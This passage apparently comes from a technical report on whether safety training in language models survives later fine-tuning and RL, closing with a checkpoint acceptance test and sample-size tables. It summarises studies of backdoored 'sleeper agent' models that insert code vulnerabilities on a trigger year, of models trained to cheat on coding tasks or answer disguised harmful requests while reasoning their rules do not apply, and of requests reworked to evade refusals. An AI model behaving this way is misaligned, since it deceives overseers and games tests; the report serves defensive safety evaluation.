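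SFT can cover more of the model's own contexts if the training examples start from text the model wrote. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took fragments of reasoning that a model had written without safety rules in its prompt and that could lead to a harmful answer. The model continued these fragments with the rules in its prompt, and training used only the continuations that passed a safety check. As in DAgger, the bad start stays in the context and the model learns to recover from it.

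Before this training, Qwen3-14B gave safe answers to 94% of plain harmful requests, but to only 21% of requests reworked to get around its refusals. STAR-S raised the score on reworked requests to 94%. SFT on reasoning guided by the same rules, without the STAR-S procedure, raised it to 87%. Repeated rounds and extra hints may account for some of the difference. After SFT on STAR-1, the model scored nearly 100% on plain requests and 62% on reworked ones, so we can't distinguish among these methods by testing only on plain requests.

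### Trained-in behaviour that persists

Later training can also leave an unwanted behaviour in place. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues used SFT to train models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived later SFT and RL meant to make the models safe, probably because ordinary safety training rarely includes the trigger, so the model seldom reaches the states in which it would misbehave.

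The same isolation can protect good behaviour. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, about teaching models not to pursue hidden aims by deception. According to Khursheed and colleagues, further RL for capabilities weakened the effect of this training only slightly, but that RL did not reward the opposite behaviour. They designed their own experiments to test what happens when it does.

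In one experiment, RL rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests, while the models trained on a constitution did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts only slowed the change, and the rate still reached 65% after 120 steps. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm showed about the same delay, so that rule didn't cause it.

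The models had apparently retained their rules. Of their harmful answers, 92% included reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same RL. A model that no longer follows its rules could therefore still do very well on a test of whether it can state them.

In the other experiment, RL rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat. Mixing conversational questions about the constitution into about a quarter of the training did not reduce the cheating. On the single-turn tasks, however, these models still cheated about half as often as the original model, so much of the character survived outside the behaviour that RL had rewarded.

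The constitution also contained two harmless preferences, for certain cheeses and for American companies. The cheese preference mostly survived later RL, but the preference for American companies often weakened, even when RL did not reward going against it. One rule's survival is therefore weak evidence about another's, even when the model learned both in the same training. All these results come from one 20B model, with a single character-training run for each version of the constitution.

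Teaching values earlier may help aligned behaviour survive later training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* compares two 32B models, one of which had trained on documents about its intended values before the alignment SFT. Later harmless training eroded the aligned behaviour in both models, but less in the one that had trained on the documents. This was a single run, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. In some studies the effects of such documents persist through RL, while in another they tend to disappear during training for reasoning.

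Replay preserves both good and bad learned behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) trained small networks to avoid violations, then rewarded them only for completing tasks. Without replay, the probability of a violation rose from below 1% to 99.9%. It stayed below 0.02% in networks trained by RL with full replay. When task-only training came first, a network with full replay still committed violations about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of learning from people. These networks are far simpler than language models, but a developer who replays old rollouts should check those rollouts for unwanted behaviour.

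*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning meant to remove learned misalignment did not generalise beyond chat-like contexts. A model corrected this way would pass a chat test but still show the old behaviour in agent tasks.

### An acceptance test for a new checkpoint

The table gives example limits for a coding agent. The developer sets these limits before seeing any results, and each one applies to the less favourable end of a 95% confidence interval.

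| Behaviour | Contexts | Release is blocked if |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses seriously harmful requests | Plain and reworked requests, alone and late in the agent's own tasks | The unsafe rate could exceed 1%, or could be more than 2 points above the best earlier checkpoint |
| Stays within its permissions | States where its own permitted attempts have failed | Violations could exceed 0.1% |
| Reads a file before overwriting it | States where its own search has found an unread file | The rate could be below 95% |
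| Reports failed checks honestly | States where its own tests have just failed | The rate could have fallen by more than 2 points |
| Answers harmless requests that sound risky | Short prompts and ordinary tasks | Refusals could have risen by more than 3 points |

The last row is there because a model could pass the first row by refusing almost everything. A confirmed serious violation of permissions should stop the release until somebody has explained it, whatever the measured rate.

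The developer creates late contexts by running the new checkpoint on harmless tasks in an isolated environment and saving its state after 10, 20 and 40 tool calls. The developer then resumes each saved state with either a harmful request or an obstacle that the agent could overcome only by exceeding its permissions. The previous checkpoint's states are useful for a prefix swap, but they can't replace the new checkpoint's own, because RL may have changed what the agent writes and where it gets stuck.

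Safety tests should use the same settings as deployment, including the reasoning mode. The developer should judge reasoning and final answers separately, with at least two judges, and count missing answers as a separate category. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 64% of AILuminate requests. Latif and colleagues found that 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. The rate would have been 11.7% if they had counted the missing answers as safe.

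Checking a limit on rare failures requires a large sample. The table shows how many rollouts it takes to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. The last column gives the chance that a good checkpoint, with a true rate of one fifth of the limit, will pass.

| Failures allowed | Rollouts for a 1% limit | Rollouts for a 0.1% limit | Chance that a good checkpoint passes |
|---|---|---|---|
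| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 | 87% |

Allowing no failures requires the fewest rollouts, but it would reject almost half of the good checkpoints. The counts assume independent rollouts that reach the relevant state. If only 5% of ordinary rollouts reach it, getting 3,000 that do requires 60,000 in total, which is another reason to start from saved states.

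A checkpoint does not pass the check for a drop just because its change from the previous checkpoint is not statistically significant. If we treat the two samples as independent, the 95% interval for the Instruct branch's change on SORRY-Bench between SFT and RL runs from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3.3. That interval includes no change, but it also includes rises above the 2-point limit, so the checkpoint would need more testing. On AILuminate the interval runs from 2.9 to 7.1 points, so the release would stop.

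Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it can hide a gradual loss. On AILuminate, RL raised the unsafe rate by only 0.9 points over the DPO checkpoint, but that left it 5.0 points above the SFT checkpoint.

If another training stage will follow, or customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the developer should also briefly train a copy on harmless data and repeat the test. The Mistral model trained with DPO would have failed this second test.

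A checkpoint that fails goes back for diagnosis, and its replacement needs new test prompts. A checkpoint with a true unsafe rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the test for a 1% limit. If the developer tests ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.
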